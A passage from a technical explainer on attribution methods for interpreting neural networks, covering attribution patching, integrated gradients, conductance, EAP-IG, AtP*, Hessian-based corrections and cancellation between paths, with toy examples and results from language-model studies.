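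The total also depends on the boundary. It is still −2.1 before A, but after B it is −2.01, the true change. Moving the boundary past B replaces the linear estimate of B's response (−0.3·6 = −1.8) with the actual change in B's output (−1.71), which accounts for the 0.09 difference between the totals. In general, the totals on either side of a component differ by the gap between the actual and linearly predicted changes in its output, multiplied by the gradient at that output. The totals at two neighbouring boundaries can be equal and both wrong, because the component between them may be linear, as A is.

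The errors grow quickly for larger changes. If the other run has x = 0, the totals are −21, −21 and −12, and only the last is correct. Patching in the opposite direction, from x = 1 into the run on x = 0, makes the estimate at the middle boundary far too small instead of far too large. The estimate is 3, because the gradient there is now 1, while the true change is 12.

In a real transformer, even the total at the last boundary isn't the exact change, because a layer normalisation follows it. With a baseline of zero, that total is zero, like the totals before a normalisation in the previous section, although deleting the stream would destroy the output. Nanda expected estimates for the whole stream to be nearly perfect close to the output, but found that normalisation made them inaccurate. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching approximated real patching poorly for the whole residual stream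 and the first MLP, but well for individual heads and the outputs of the other layers. A single head's output is usually a small part of the stream and points in a different direction from it, so normalisation affects it less. The individual scores in a cut can therefore be more reliable than their total.

Adding scores across layers again counts some routes twice. In the toy model with x = 0.9 as the other run, A scores −0.2·7 = −1.4 and B scores −1.71. These add up to −3.11, but the true change is −2.01. Nanda likewise warns that although the scores of the attention heads in layer 7 add up to the score of that attention layer, one can't add the score of a head in layer 8 to them.

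### Direct and total effects

Component A's score of −1.4 is its total effect on the output, the sum of −0.2 from the direct connection and −1.2 from the route through B. An ordinary backward pass always gives the total, because the gradient at A collects contributions from every later component.

Stopping the gradient at the intermediate components isolates the direct effect. B still outputs 9 in the forward pass, but the backward pass treats this 9 as a constant. The gradient at A is then 1 instead of 7, and the score is −0.2. Nanda does this by saving B's output in one run and inserting the saved copy in a second run on the same prompt. The value doesn't change, but the program no longer links it to B's input.

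An edge score in edge attribution patching combines the sender's direct effect on the receiver with the receiver's total effect on R. The sender's effect is direct because only the signal on that connection changes, while the receiver's effect is total because it includes effects through all later components. Computing the direct effect requires no stopped gradients because the sender's output enters the receiver's input unchanged.

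Connections between individual MLP neurons are harder to score, because a signal from one neuron to another may pass through attention heads or other MLPs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) scores such a connection by multiplying the value of the source neuron, the derivative of the target neuron with respect to the source, and the derivative of R with respect to the target. If nothing blocks the gradient in the backward pass from the target, the second factor includes routes through neurons in other MLPs. Stopping the gradient at the MLPs in between removes these routes but keeps those through attention, so "direct" here means "without passing through another MLP".

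They compared both versions on Llama 3.1 8B, using a task that requires matching the verb to a singular or plural subject. They selected the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections. They then kept only the highest-scoring connections and set neurons left without any to their average values. With stopped gradients, about 100,000 connections preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb form. The version with total effects did worse at every number of connections, as did a method that averages gradients over several points. Total effects probably did worse because they count some effects twice. If neuron 1 affects neuron 3 only through neuron 2, the total effect gives a strong connection from 1 to 3 as well as the two real ones, and the extra connection takes the place of another that the task needs.

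### Steering attribution

Attribution patching compares two fixed runs, whereas the steering attribution in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* follows the effect of a quantity that the experimenter can vary continuously. The researchers compute a vector that represents a concept such as "bread", multiply it by a strength s and add it to the residual stream at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B, a 62-layer language model. They then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Steering attribution estimates which internal features carry the influence of s to a target R, such as the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No".

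The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that approximates a vector inside the model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its activation A is the amount of that direction in the sum. If z is the residual stream at one token position, the reconstruction error e is the part of z that the features leave out.

The features at one layer, together with the errors at all token positions, form a complete cut, the study's term for a cut as defined in the first section. The chain rule then gives:

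∂R/∂s = Σ (∂R/∂A)·(∂A/∂s) + Σ (∂R/∂z)·(∂e/∂s)

The first sum runs over all features and token positions, and the second over all token positions. Each feature's term has two factors. The steering gradient ∂A/∂s measures how strongly the feature responds to the injection, and the gradient attribution ∂R/∂A measures how strongly the target responds to the feature.

Neither factor alone is enough to score a signal. In the small network, with x as s and y as the target, a1 responds twice as strongly to x as a2 does (1 against 0.5), but the derivative of y is 0 with respect to a1 and 1.5 with respect to a2. The products are 0 and 0.75, so the whole effect passes through a2 in this measure. The study found a similar mismatch in Gemma, where the features that react strongly to the injection only partly overlap with those that strongly affect the answer.

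The error term can be large. Suppose a dictionary for the pair (a1, a2) had only one feature, whose activation is a1. The error would then contain a2. The feature's term would be 0 and the error's term would be 0.75, so a graph that showed only the feature would miss the entire effect. The sum over features approximates the total effect only to the extent that the dictionary captures the parts of the stream that affect the output.

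With the error included, the decomposition is exact and has the same total at every complete cut. In the toy model, the derivative of R with respect to x is 21 at x = 1, calculated as 21·1 before A, 7·3 between A and B, and 1·21 after B. Attribution patching gives different totals at different boundaries because it multiplies a local slope by a finite change in the signal, whereas steering attribution multiplies two local slopes.

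The total is exact only for a tiny change in s, but the injection is large. The researchers therefore integrate the products, adding them up over many strengths from zero to the full value. They divide the result by the actual change in R, so that the scores in a complete cut add up to 1, and call each feature's share its node importance. The weight of a connection between two features is the product of three derivatives: the upstream feature with respect to s, the downstream feature with respect to the upstream one, and R with respect to the downstream feature.

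One forward-mode sweep and one backward pass compute both factors for all features at a given strength. By the study's estimate, the pair is equivalent to four forward passes, so K strengths take the equivalent of 4K forward passes. This total doesn't depend on the number of features, which matters because each dictionary in the experiment has about 262,000.

In the results for whole layers, the MLP in layer 45 stood out, with a strong positive score for most concepts. The MLP in layer 38, directly after the injection, also scored positively for several. As before, one can't add these shares across layers. Interventions support the result for layer 45. Replacing that MLP's output with its average from runs without injection reduced the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer. The layer 45 MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when the researchers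 copied its output into a run without injection.

The attention results have less support. Attention layers 39 and 61 scored highly for several concepts, yet ablating whole attention layers barely changed the detection rate. The study doesn't show whether other components compensate when an attention layer is missing or the attribution exaggerates the role of these layers.

The graph for "bread" shows signals from the injected vector converging on feature 9959 in layer 45, a "gate" feature that promotes the answer "No" and that the injection normally suppresses. This feature also ranked first by another score, its activation multiplied by its direct effect on the difference between "Yes" and "No". The researchers attribute that ranking to their ablation analysis and treat the match as independent confirmation, but the ablations came afterwards and removed top-ranked gates in progressively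 larger groups. Resetting these gates to their values without injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. This is good evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't establish that 9959 matters more than any other member.

At the other end of the same ranking, ablating the 200 features with the strongest direct push towards "Yes" had no meaningful effect on detection, and copying their values into runs without injection produced almost no detections. A feature can therefore have a high direct score but no measurable role in the behaviour, so the agreement between two scores about feature 9959 is weaker evidence of its role than a test on that feature alone.

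There is better evidence for the connections into feature 9959. When the researchers ablated the earlier features that normally suppress it, its activation roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. Ablating features with weak attribution barely changed it. But the graph depends on the conditions of the run. When the researchers added a second vector, which they had trained to improve detection, feature 9959 lost its importance and the attribution moved to features in layers 58 to 61. They report the same pattern for all 28 concepts they tested.

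## Saturation and integrated gradients

A score that multiplies a signal by a derivative is zero wherever the derivative is zero, even if the output depends on the signal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has one input and one hidden unit:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and y is 0. As x rises to 1, y also rises to 1. Beyond that point, the ReLU outputs 0 and y stays at 1. The derivative at x = 2 is 0, so x gets a score of 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised y from 0 to 1. The derivative at x = 0 is 1, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives 2, twice the actual change in y.

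Attention heads saturate in the same way. A head compares a query vector at one token position with a key vector at each position it can attend to, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens whose scores differ by d, the first token's weight is w = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The slope of w with respect to d is w(1 − w), which is close to zero when the head attends almost entirely to one token. At d = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If d is −6 on the other prompt, patching lowers the first token's weight by 0.995, but the derivative predicts a fall of only 0.03.

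In Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights, Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching ranked many queries and keys far too low. For many of them, replacing the query or key changed the attention weights a great deal, which suggests that saturation was the cause.

### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, uses the slope at every point between a baseline and the actual input. Let x′ be the baseline and x the input, and let α run from 0 to 1 so that the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves from one to the other in a straight line. By the chain rule, the output F changes with α at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂F/∂xᵢ over the inputs. Adding up this rate along the line gives the total change:

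F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) dα

Each term of the sum is the score of one input, which equals the change in that input times the average slope along the line. In the saturated network, the slope is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 0.5·2 = 1, which is the true change in the output.

The equation also shows that the scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over a number of points, and they recommend 20 to 300. With only five evenly spaced points, the last at x = 2, the score in the example is 0.8.

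Averaging also corrects the totals at a layer boundary. In the toy transformer from the previous section, the stream starts at x, A adds 2x, and B adds the square of the stream. Patching from x = 1 to x = 0 changes the output by −12, but the attribution patching scores between A and B added up to −21. Moving the stream in a straight line from 3 to 0 lowers the gradient at B's input from 6 to 0, with an average of 3:

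| Connection | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Real patch of this connection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → B | −6 | −3 | −5 |
| A → B | −12 | −6 | −8 |
| x → output | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A → output | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | −21 | −12 | −16 |

The integrated scores have the right total, but two of them differ from the effect of a real patch. B squares the sum of two signals, 1 and 2, so its output is 1 + 4 plus a joint term of 4. Removing either signal removes the whole joint term, so adding the effects of the two real patches counts it twice. Integrated gradients assigns half of it to each connection. When signals interact this way, no method's scores can equal each individual effect and also add up to the combined effect.

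### Hidden units and connections

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend the method to hidden units with a score they call conductance. The network's input still moves in a straight line from the baseline, and each hidden unit h takes whatever values the network gives it on the way. At each step, one multiplies the slope of the output with respect to h by the change in h:

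conductance of h = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h)·(dh/dα) dα

In the saturated network, the hidden unit ReLU(1 − x) falls from 1 to 0 as x moves from 0 to 2. The slope of y with respect to this unit is −1 throughout, so its conductance is 1. The steering attribution described earlier is the same calculation with the strength of the injected vector in place of x.

By the chain rule, the conductances in any one layer, or across any other cut through the network, add up to F(x) − F(x′), even if the units aren't ReLUs. Conservation therefore holds at the tanh unit where it failed for gradient-times-weight scores. As the unit's incoming sum moves from 0 to 2, its slope integrates to 0.96, the full change in its output, so the total entering the unit equals the total leaving it.

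Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with ablation in an image classifier, using 100 images and the 10 top-scoring filters for each (a filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image). The effect of ablating a filter had a correlation of 0.79 with its conductance and 0.92 with its activation times gradient. They argue that ablating filters one at a time favours activation times gradient because this kind of ablation resembles taking a derivative over a larger step. The toy example supports part of this argument, since a complete score has to divide joint effects among units, while an ablation counts them in full. Conductance still found filters that matter, as ablating an average of 3.7 of them was enough to change the predicted label.

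For connections in a transformer, the usual version is EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced. It blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in m different proportions and runs the whole model on each blend. If o and o′ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and v is the receiver's input, the score is:

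(o′ − o) · (average of ∂L/∂v over the m blends)

L is a loss, usually the task measure with its sign reversed. EAP-IG interpolates only the embeddings, not the signals on the connections. The score uses only the two end values of the sender's output, not its values in the blended runs, so EAP-IG lacks the completeness of conductance. Suppose a sender computes u = ReLU(x − 1) and the output is u². As x moves from 0 to 2, the output rises by 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in u, which is 1, by the average slope of the output with respect to u, which is 0.5, and gets 0.5. Conductance gives the correct 1 because it multiplies the slope at each step by the change in u at that step, then adds the products.

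EAP-IG takes little compute because each blended run gives the gradients for all connections at once. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. The related method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* interpolates component outputs instead, which takes more compute in deeper models. Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well as EAP-IG. Blending also makes the KL divergence usable, because its gradient isn't zero on the blends.

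Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG scores with real patching effects on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The correlation was above 0.8 on every task and always higher than for scores without integration. But EAP-IG's errors weren't consistently smaller, and its ranking of all connections was further from the ranking by real patching. The improvement was roughly among the 50 strongest connections, which matter most for finding a small set that carries a behaviour. For example, on a subject-verb agreement task, the scores without integration didn't reflect the importance of the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP.

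High attribution scores still need testing. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used EAP-IG with five steps to find the components that make two language models of about 3 billion weights overstate their confidence in wrong answers. In Llama-3.2-3B, several MLPs in the first five layers ranked among the top ten components but had no effect when ablated one at a time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these MLPs only relay the signal. However, they ablated each component only at the last token, while the two prompts being compared differ earlier, in the answer the model is rating. The early MLPs may affect the output through those earlier tokens, so the result doesn't prove that the attribution was wrong.

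### Recomputing the softmax

In the saturated network, only the slope into the hidden unit is zero. The slope of y with respect to the unit's output is −1, and multiplying it by the actual change in that output, from 1 to 0, gives the correct score of 1 without integration. The first fix in AtP*, Kramár and colleagues' improved version of attribution patching, applies this idea to attention by recomputing the softmax exactly and using derivatives only for the rest of the model.

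To score a query:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save its queries.
2. Run the clean prompt and save its keys and attention weights.
3. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the attention weights that a real patch would produce.
4. Multiply the change in the attention weights by the derivative of R with respect to them, taken on the clean prompt.

In the two-token example, suppose R rises by 2 when the head's attention moves from the second token to the first. Ordinary attribution patching estimates that the patch lowers R by 0.06, while the repaired version estimates that it raises R by 1.99.

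Keys take more work because changing one key alters the attention weights of every query that can attend to it, so the results have to be added up over all those queries. For a prompt of T tokens, the obvious method takes on the order of T³ operations, but Kramár and colleagues found one that takes on the order of T². Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

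On one prompt pair in Pythia-12B, the repair corrected many cases where attribution patching had ranked an important query or key too low. It accounted for most of the gain from AtP*, which also drops gradients from one layer at a time to reduce cancellation. The repair applies only to the softmax directly after the patched query or key. If a signal has to pass through a saturated softmax in a later layer, the estimate still relies on a derivative near zero.

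### Scaling everything from zero

Integrated gradients gives the unit a1 in the small network from the first section a score of 0, even though setting a1 to zero lowers y by 0.5. In that network, a1 = 2, a2 = 1, b1 = ReLU(a1 + a2), b2 = ReLU(2·a1 − a2) and y = b1 − 0.5·b2. The derivative of y with respect to a1 is 0 at these values. It stays 0 as a1 and a2 move together from zero to their actual values, because b1 and b2 stay active along the whole path.

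Moving a1 alone from 0 to 2, with a2 fixed at 1, gives a different result. The unit b2 is off until a1 reaches 0.5. Up to that point the slope is 1, and after it the slope is 0. The integral is 0.5, which equals the effect of ablating a1. The score therefore depends on the route from the baseline:

| Method | a1 | a2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move both together | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Move a1 first, then a2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
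| Move a2 first, then a1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Ablate each unit alone | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The same limit applies to any ReLU network without biases when the baseline is zero. Multiplying all the inputs by the same positive number multiplies the sum arriving at every unit by that number. No sum changes sign, so no unit switches on or off, and the gradient is the same all along the line from the baseline to the input. The integrated score therefore equals the ordinary gradient times the input.

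Integration worked on y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) because the biases stayed fixed while x moved, so the hidden unit switched off partway along the path. If we treat the biases as inputs and scale them from zero too, the hidden unit is off along the whole path, so x scores 0 and the output bias gets the full 1.

Normalisation layers cause a related problem. Shrinking a vector towards zero barely changes its normalised version until the vector is almost zero. Nearly all the change in the output therefore happens very near the baseline, and averaging gradients over a few points can miss it.

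### The argument for a straight line

If the route affects the scores, one needs a reason to prefer a particular route. Sundararajan and colleagues look for it in axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method should have. They name four that they say only path methods satisfy, meaning methods that integrate the gradient along some route from the baseline to the input:

- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
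- Completeness: the scores add up to the change in the output.
- Dummy: an input that the function doesn't depend on scores zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their scores.

To choose among paths, Sundararajan and colleagues add symmetry, which requires equal scores for two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry, but averaging over several paths can preserve it too. For the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller input, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to x₁. Changing the inputs one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

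*Interpretability*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replaces symmetry with a requirement about coordinates. A hidden layer's activations form a vector, which one can describe using any set of axes. If one axis points from the baseline straight to the activation vector, the components along all the other axes are zero, so that axis should get the entire attribution. Only a straight path from the baseline guarantees this, because any other path leaves the axis and, for some functions, assigns attribution to a direction in which the layer has no activation.

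This fifth axiom rules out the route in the table that gives a1 its ablation effect, because that route moves one unit at a time and so leaves the straight line. Whether this justifies rejecting the route depends on the layer. Apollo Research argues that hidden layers have no obviously preferred axes, which fits the residual stream. The argument is less convincing for ReLU units, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately and would compute something different in rotated coordinates.

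The proof also has a gap. To show that the four axioms allow only path methods, it relies on Friedman's theorem about sharing a project's cost among its participants. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out that Friedman assumes costs never fall when demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall when an input rises, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly. Methods that use paths on which an input temporarily moves backwards satisfy the four axioms, but the theorem excludes them.

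Lundstrom and colleagues restore the result by adding the axiom that no input may get a negative score if the output never falls as the inputs move from the baseline to their actual values. For networks with smooth functions, the only remaining methods are averages over paths on which no input moves backwards, and under some conditions the result extends to ReLU networks. Apollo Research's argument relies on Friedman's theorem, so it also needs this axiom. But forbidding backward movement would exclude many cases of conductance, because hidden units can rise and fall while the input moves in a straight line.

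*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives other sets of axioms that lead to the straight-line path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts this agreement in the method's favour but notes that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

### Baselines and the dispute over completeness

Even if the axioms determine the path, they don't determine the baseline. Apollo Research considers zero and the average activation, and finds problems with both. One is how to treat biases, which determines whether x scores 1 or 0 in the saturated network. Another is that baselines in neighbouring layers may not match. If a ReLU receives −1 on one example and 1 on another, its average input is 0, which the ReLU maps to 0, but its average output is 0.5. The scores entering the unit then account for a change from 0, while the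 scores leaving it account for a change from 0.5. A zero baseline has the same problem with a sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 when its input is 0. Apollo Research reports no principled way to choose a baseline.

A common baseline for images is a black picture. Lundstrom and colleagues note that any black pixel scores zero because it matches the baseline, even if it is part of a blackbird. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a setting that carries hidden assumptions about what it means for a feature to be missing. In language models, a second prompt can serve as the baseline, and the problem is then to choose one that provides the right contrast.

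In the comments on Apollo Research's post, one reader rejected integrated gradients, arguing that there is no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline, whether the baseline is zero or the average. The reader also objected that attributions don't need completeness and that no sensible method can provide it. An author replied, tentatively, that scores without some limit on their total are hardly attributions at all.

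A network with two redundant inputs illustrates the drawbacks of both positions. Let y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), with a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero. Removing either input leaves y at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. Ablating one input at a time gives both a score of 0, so neither appears to matter. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5, so the scores sum to the output. But these scores come entirely from the half of the path nearer the baseline, where a + b is less than 1, and the network isn't in any of those states when it produces its answer. The objection is right when the goal is to predict the effect of removing a single input, and completeness doesn't help with that. Completeness is useful for dividing an output among all the signals in a cut, where scores of zero for both inputs would leave the output unexplained.

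Integrated gradients is slower than ablation for a single connection, because it takes several backward passes, while an ablation takes one forward pass. But it can be faster when one wants the scores of all connections between two layers.

### A second-order correction

Another way to deal with a changing slope is to estimate how fast it changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, start from the Taylor expansion behind attribution patching and keep one more term. If patching changes an activation by δ, then:

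change in R ≈ δ·∂R/∂a + ½·δᵀHδ

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of R with respect to the activation. In the toy transformer, the stream between A and B is 3, the gradient is 7 and the second derivative is 2. For δ = −3, the first term is −21 and the second is +9. Their sum, −12, is exact because R is a quadratic function of the stream.

Two backward passes can compute the vector Hδ without computing the whole matrix H. The first computes the gradient, and the second differentiates the product of the gradient and δ. Zhang and Wang call this method HVP, for Hessian-vector product, and estimate that it takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass.

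One study concludes that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the response of the whole network after the patched component, rather than from the local curvature of the component's own activation function. In three families of models, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting for local curvature alone produced errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

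Zhang and Wang think this explains why earlier repairs such as AtP* are incomplete. The evidence is weaker for AtP* than for a correction based on local curvature, because AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly instead of estimating its curve. They also left AtP* out of their comparison, because it repairs queries and keys and they tested attention heads and MLP neurons.

The correction doesn't solve complete saturation. At x = 2, the first and second derivatives of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) are both zero, so the corrected score is still 0. The same is true of a1 in the small network. For the two-token softmax, the correction changes the estimate from −0.03 to −0.21, still far from the true value of −0.995.

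For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K equal steps and recompute both terms at the start of each. Under their smoothness assumptions, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K². With five steps, the softmax estimate is −0.991, but the gradients at the same five points give −0.984 without second derivatives.

They tested the method on models with 124 million to 9 billion weights. The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, as in the John and Mary prompts, and completing a factual statement.

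| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

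One step helps on most tasks, and five steps help more. The exception is Pythia-410M, whose activations change so much that a single step overshoots. With equal compute, five-step HVP and integrated gradients tied on seven of nine tasks, and HVP did better on the other two.

Curvature alone probably doesn't explain the large errors that remain. When a single head moves from one value to another, completeness means that integrated gradients must approach the effect of a real patch as the number of points grows. Yet on Pythia-410M the error was still about 18% with 35 points. This also weakens the claim that HVP beats integrated gradients with less than a third of the compute. That claim compares five-step HVP with the 35-point version, but the ten-point version had a slightly lower error than HVP.

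A more basic problem is that the HVP correction needs a separate Hessian-vector product for each component, whereas ordinary attribution patching scores every component with one backward pass. A real patch takes a single forward pass and has no approximation error. For a single head, both the HVP correction and integrating the gradient therefore take more computation than patching the head directly.

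Zhang and Wang propose to save work by correcting only the estimates that look unreliable. Their reliability score divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate, and they correct components that score above 0.3. In one example from GPT-2, attribution patching ranked a head that detects repeated words 27th, although its true rank was 7th. The head scored 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Across 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

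They report that correcting only flagged components in GPT-2 achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the reliability score already contains the second-order term, so after computing the score for every component, the one-step correction takes only an addition. Flagging therefore saves work only if the next step takes more computation, such as a correction in several steps.

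## Cancellation between paths

In the small network from the first section, the unit a1 adds 2 to the output y through b1 and subtracts 2 through b2. Its gross contribution, the sum of the absolute values, is 4, but its net contribution, which keeps the signs, is 0. A derivative-based score for a1 is therefore 0, even though setting a1 to zero lowers y from 1.5 to 1.

The two paths don't fully cancel in the ablation because b2 reaches 0 before its input stops falling. Removing a1 lowers b1 from 3 to 1, which lowers y by 2. It also lowers b2's input from 3 to −1, but the ReLU keeps b2 from going below 0, so b2 falls by 3 instead of 4. Because b2 has a weight of −0.5, its fall raises y by 1.5 instead of 2, and the ablation lowers y by 0.5 overall.

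### True zeros and false negatives

For smaller changes, such as the earlier patch of a1 from 2 to 1, b2 stays on and the score of 0 correctly gives the net effect. But a1 still affects y through each connection. Removing only its connection to b1 lowers y to −0.5, and removing only its connection to b2 raises y to 3. A unit with no outgoing connections would also score 0, and only the separate path contributions distinguish it from a1.

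A false negative occurs when a component has an effect but its score is close to zero. Suppose a component raises R by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its real effect is 1. If the estimate for the later layers is 10% too large, at −9.9, the score is 0.1. That error would hardly matter for either path alone, but it makes the component look unimportant because the two effects nearly cancel.

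If each path estimate can be wrong by a fraction ε of its size, the net score can be wrong by ε times the gross contribution, a relative error of ε · gross/|net|. The ratio of gross to net contribution therefore measures how sensitive a score is to errors in the path estimates. Here the gross contribution is 19 and the net is 1, so errors of 10% on both paths can change the score by 190%.

### Why depth and width make cancellation common

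Suppose N paths each contribute an amount of size c, with random, uncorrelated signs. The gross contribution is N·c. The square of the net contribution is N·c² plus a cross term for every pair of different paths. The cross terms are positive as often as negative, so they average to zero. The typical (root-mean-square) net contribution is therefore c·√N, which is √N times smaller than the gross contribution.

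Random weights nearly meet this assumption. Each path's contribution contains a product of weights, and any two paths differ in at least one weight. If the weights are independent and average zero, the contributions are uncorrelated even when the paths share most of their connections. ReLUs weaken the argument slightly, because a unit is more likely to be on when its incoming signals are positive.

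The following numbers are for a network with one input, one output, 10 units in each hidden layer and path contributions of size 1:

| Hidden layers | Paths (and gross contribution) | Typical net contribution | Net as a share of gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 32% |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Each extra layer of 10 units multiplies the ratio by about 3.2, and a layer of 100 units would multiply it by 10.

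Cancellation in trained networks can be weaker or stronger than random signs would produce. Paths through inactive ReLUs contribute nothing, and a few large contributions can outweigh thousands of small ones, so the effective number of paths is well below N, which reduces cancellation. Training can reduce it further by aligning the signs, so that a unit pushes the output in the same direction through most of its paths. But training can also produce paths that systematically oppose each other, which makes the net contribution smaller than it would be with random signs. In GPT-2 small, for example, some attention heads copy the correct name to the output while others suppress it.

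In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured how the signs of contributions change with depth in ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each channel (all the units of one filter), they summed the positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers, channels with a large positive total also had a large negative total, but this correlation faded with depth, and each channel's contributions became more consistently positive or negative.

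Random signs would produce the pattern in the early layers, since the positive and negative totals would each be about half of the channel's gross contribution. Melander and colleagues suggest a more systematic cause: early channels subtract what neighbouring parts of an image have in common. These explanations can't be distinguished by the correlation alone. The random-sign assumption looks weakest in the later layers, but the two totals would be less alike there anyway, because those layers have fewer image positions to add up.

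### Splitting the output into paths

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, measured cancellation path by path. They define the contribution of a path by integrating its local derivatives along the same straight line as integrated gradients:

C(path) = (x₀ − x₀′) · ∫₀¹ (product of the local derivatives along the path) dα

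Here x₀ is the input value where the path starts, and x₀′ is its baseline. In the small network with a baseline of zero, no unit switches on or off between the baseline and the input, so the formula gives the same +2, −2, +1 and +0.5 as before.

The contributions of all paths add up to the change in the output. The contribution of any part of the network, such as a unit, a connection or a group of units, is the sum over the paths through it. This sum is the integrated gradient for an input and the conductance for a hidden unit. When a part is divided into smaller parts that share no paths, their contributions add up to the contribution of the whole. Liu and colleagues call this hierarchical completeness. It puts the positive and negative totals on the same scale at every level of detail.

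Liu and colleagues note that the path formula is mathematically equivalent to the earlier influence paths that Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. Lu and colleagues asked how an LSTM carries the grammatical number of a subject forward to its verb. They divided the influence of the subject, and of nouns that interfere with the agreement, into paths through the network's gates and neurons. Liu and colleagues add hierarchical completeness, a comparison of cancellation at different levels, and a way to find the strongest paths.

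### A silent neuron

Their most detailed case is a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They looked for a "silent" neuron, one that is often active but whose contribution depends little on how active it is, and chose unit 13 in the first hidden layer. On images of the digit 3, this unit was active but contributed almost nothing to the network's score for 3.

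The unit's small net contribution to the score for 3 could mean that the paths leading on from it are all weak, or that they are strong and cancel. Liu and colleagues computed the contributions of all 16,384 paths from the unit to that score and found large positive and negative totals that almost cancelled. These totals were about as large as those for the scores for 8 and 9, to which the unit made a large net contribution. They also changed little when the baseline was a grey, white or average image instead of a black one.

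Patching gives good evidence that these opposing contributions are real, although the test covers only one unit in a small network. For every combination of image class and output score, the researchers patched all the unit's positive paths at once, then all its negative paths, then all its paths. Each time, the change in the output was close to the sum of the patched paths' contributions. For the 100 strongest paths on images of the digit 3, they also patched one path at a time while varying which other units in the layer were at their baseline values. The path contributions differed from the patching results by less than those results varied with the choice of baseline units.

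Removing a unit can change the output even when its net path contribution is zero. Liu and colleagues use a toy network that computes d = a + b − a·b. With a = −1, b = 2 and a baseline of zero, the direct path from a contributes −1 and the path through the product contributes +1, so a has a net contribution of 0. But setting a to zero lowers d from 3 to 2. The path formula, like integrated gradients, divides the product's effect of +2 equally between the two inputs, whereas setting a to zero removes all of it.

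### How much cancellation there is

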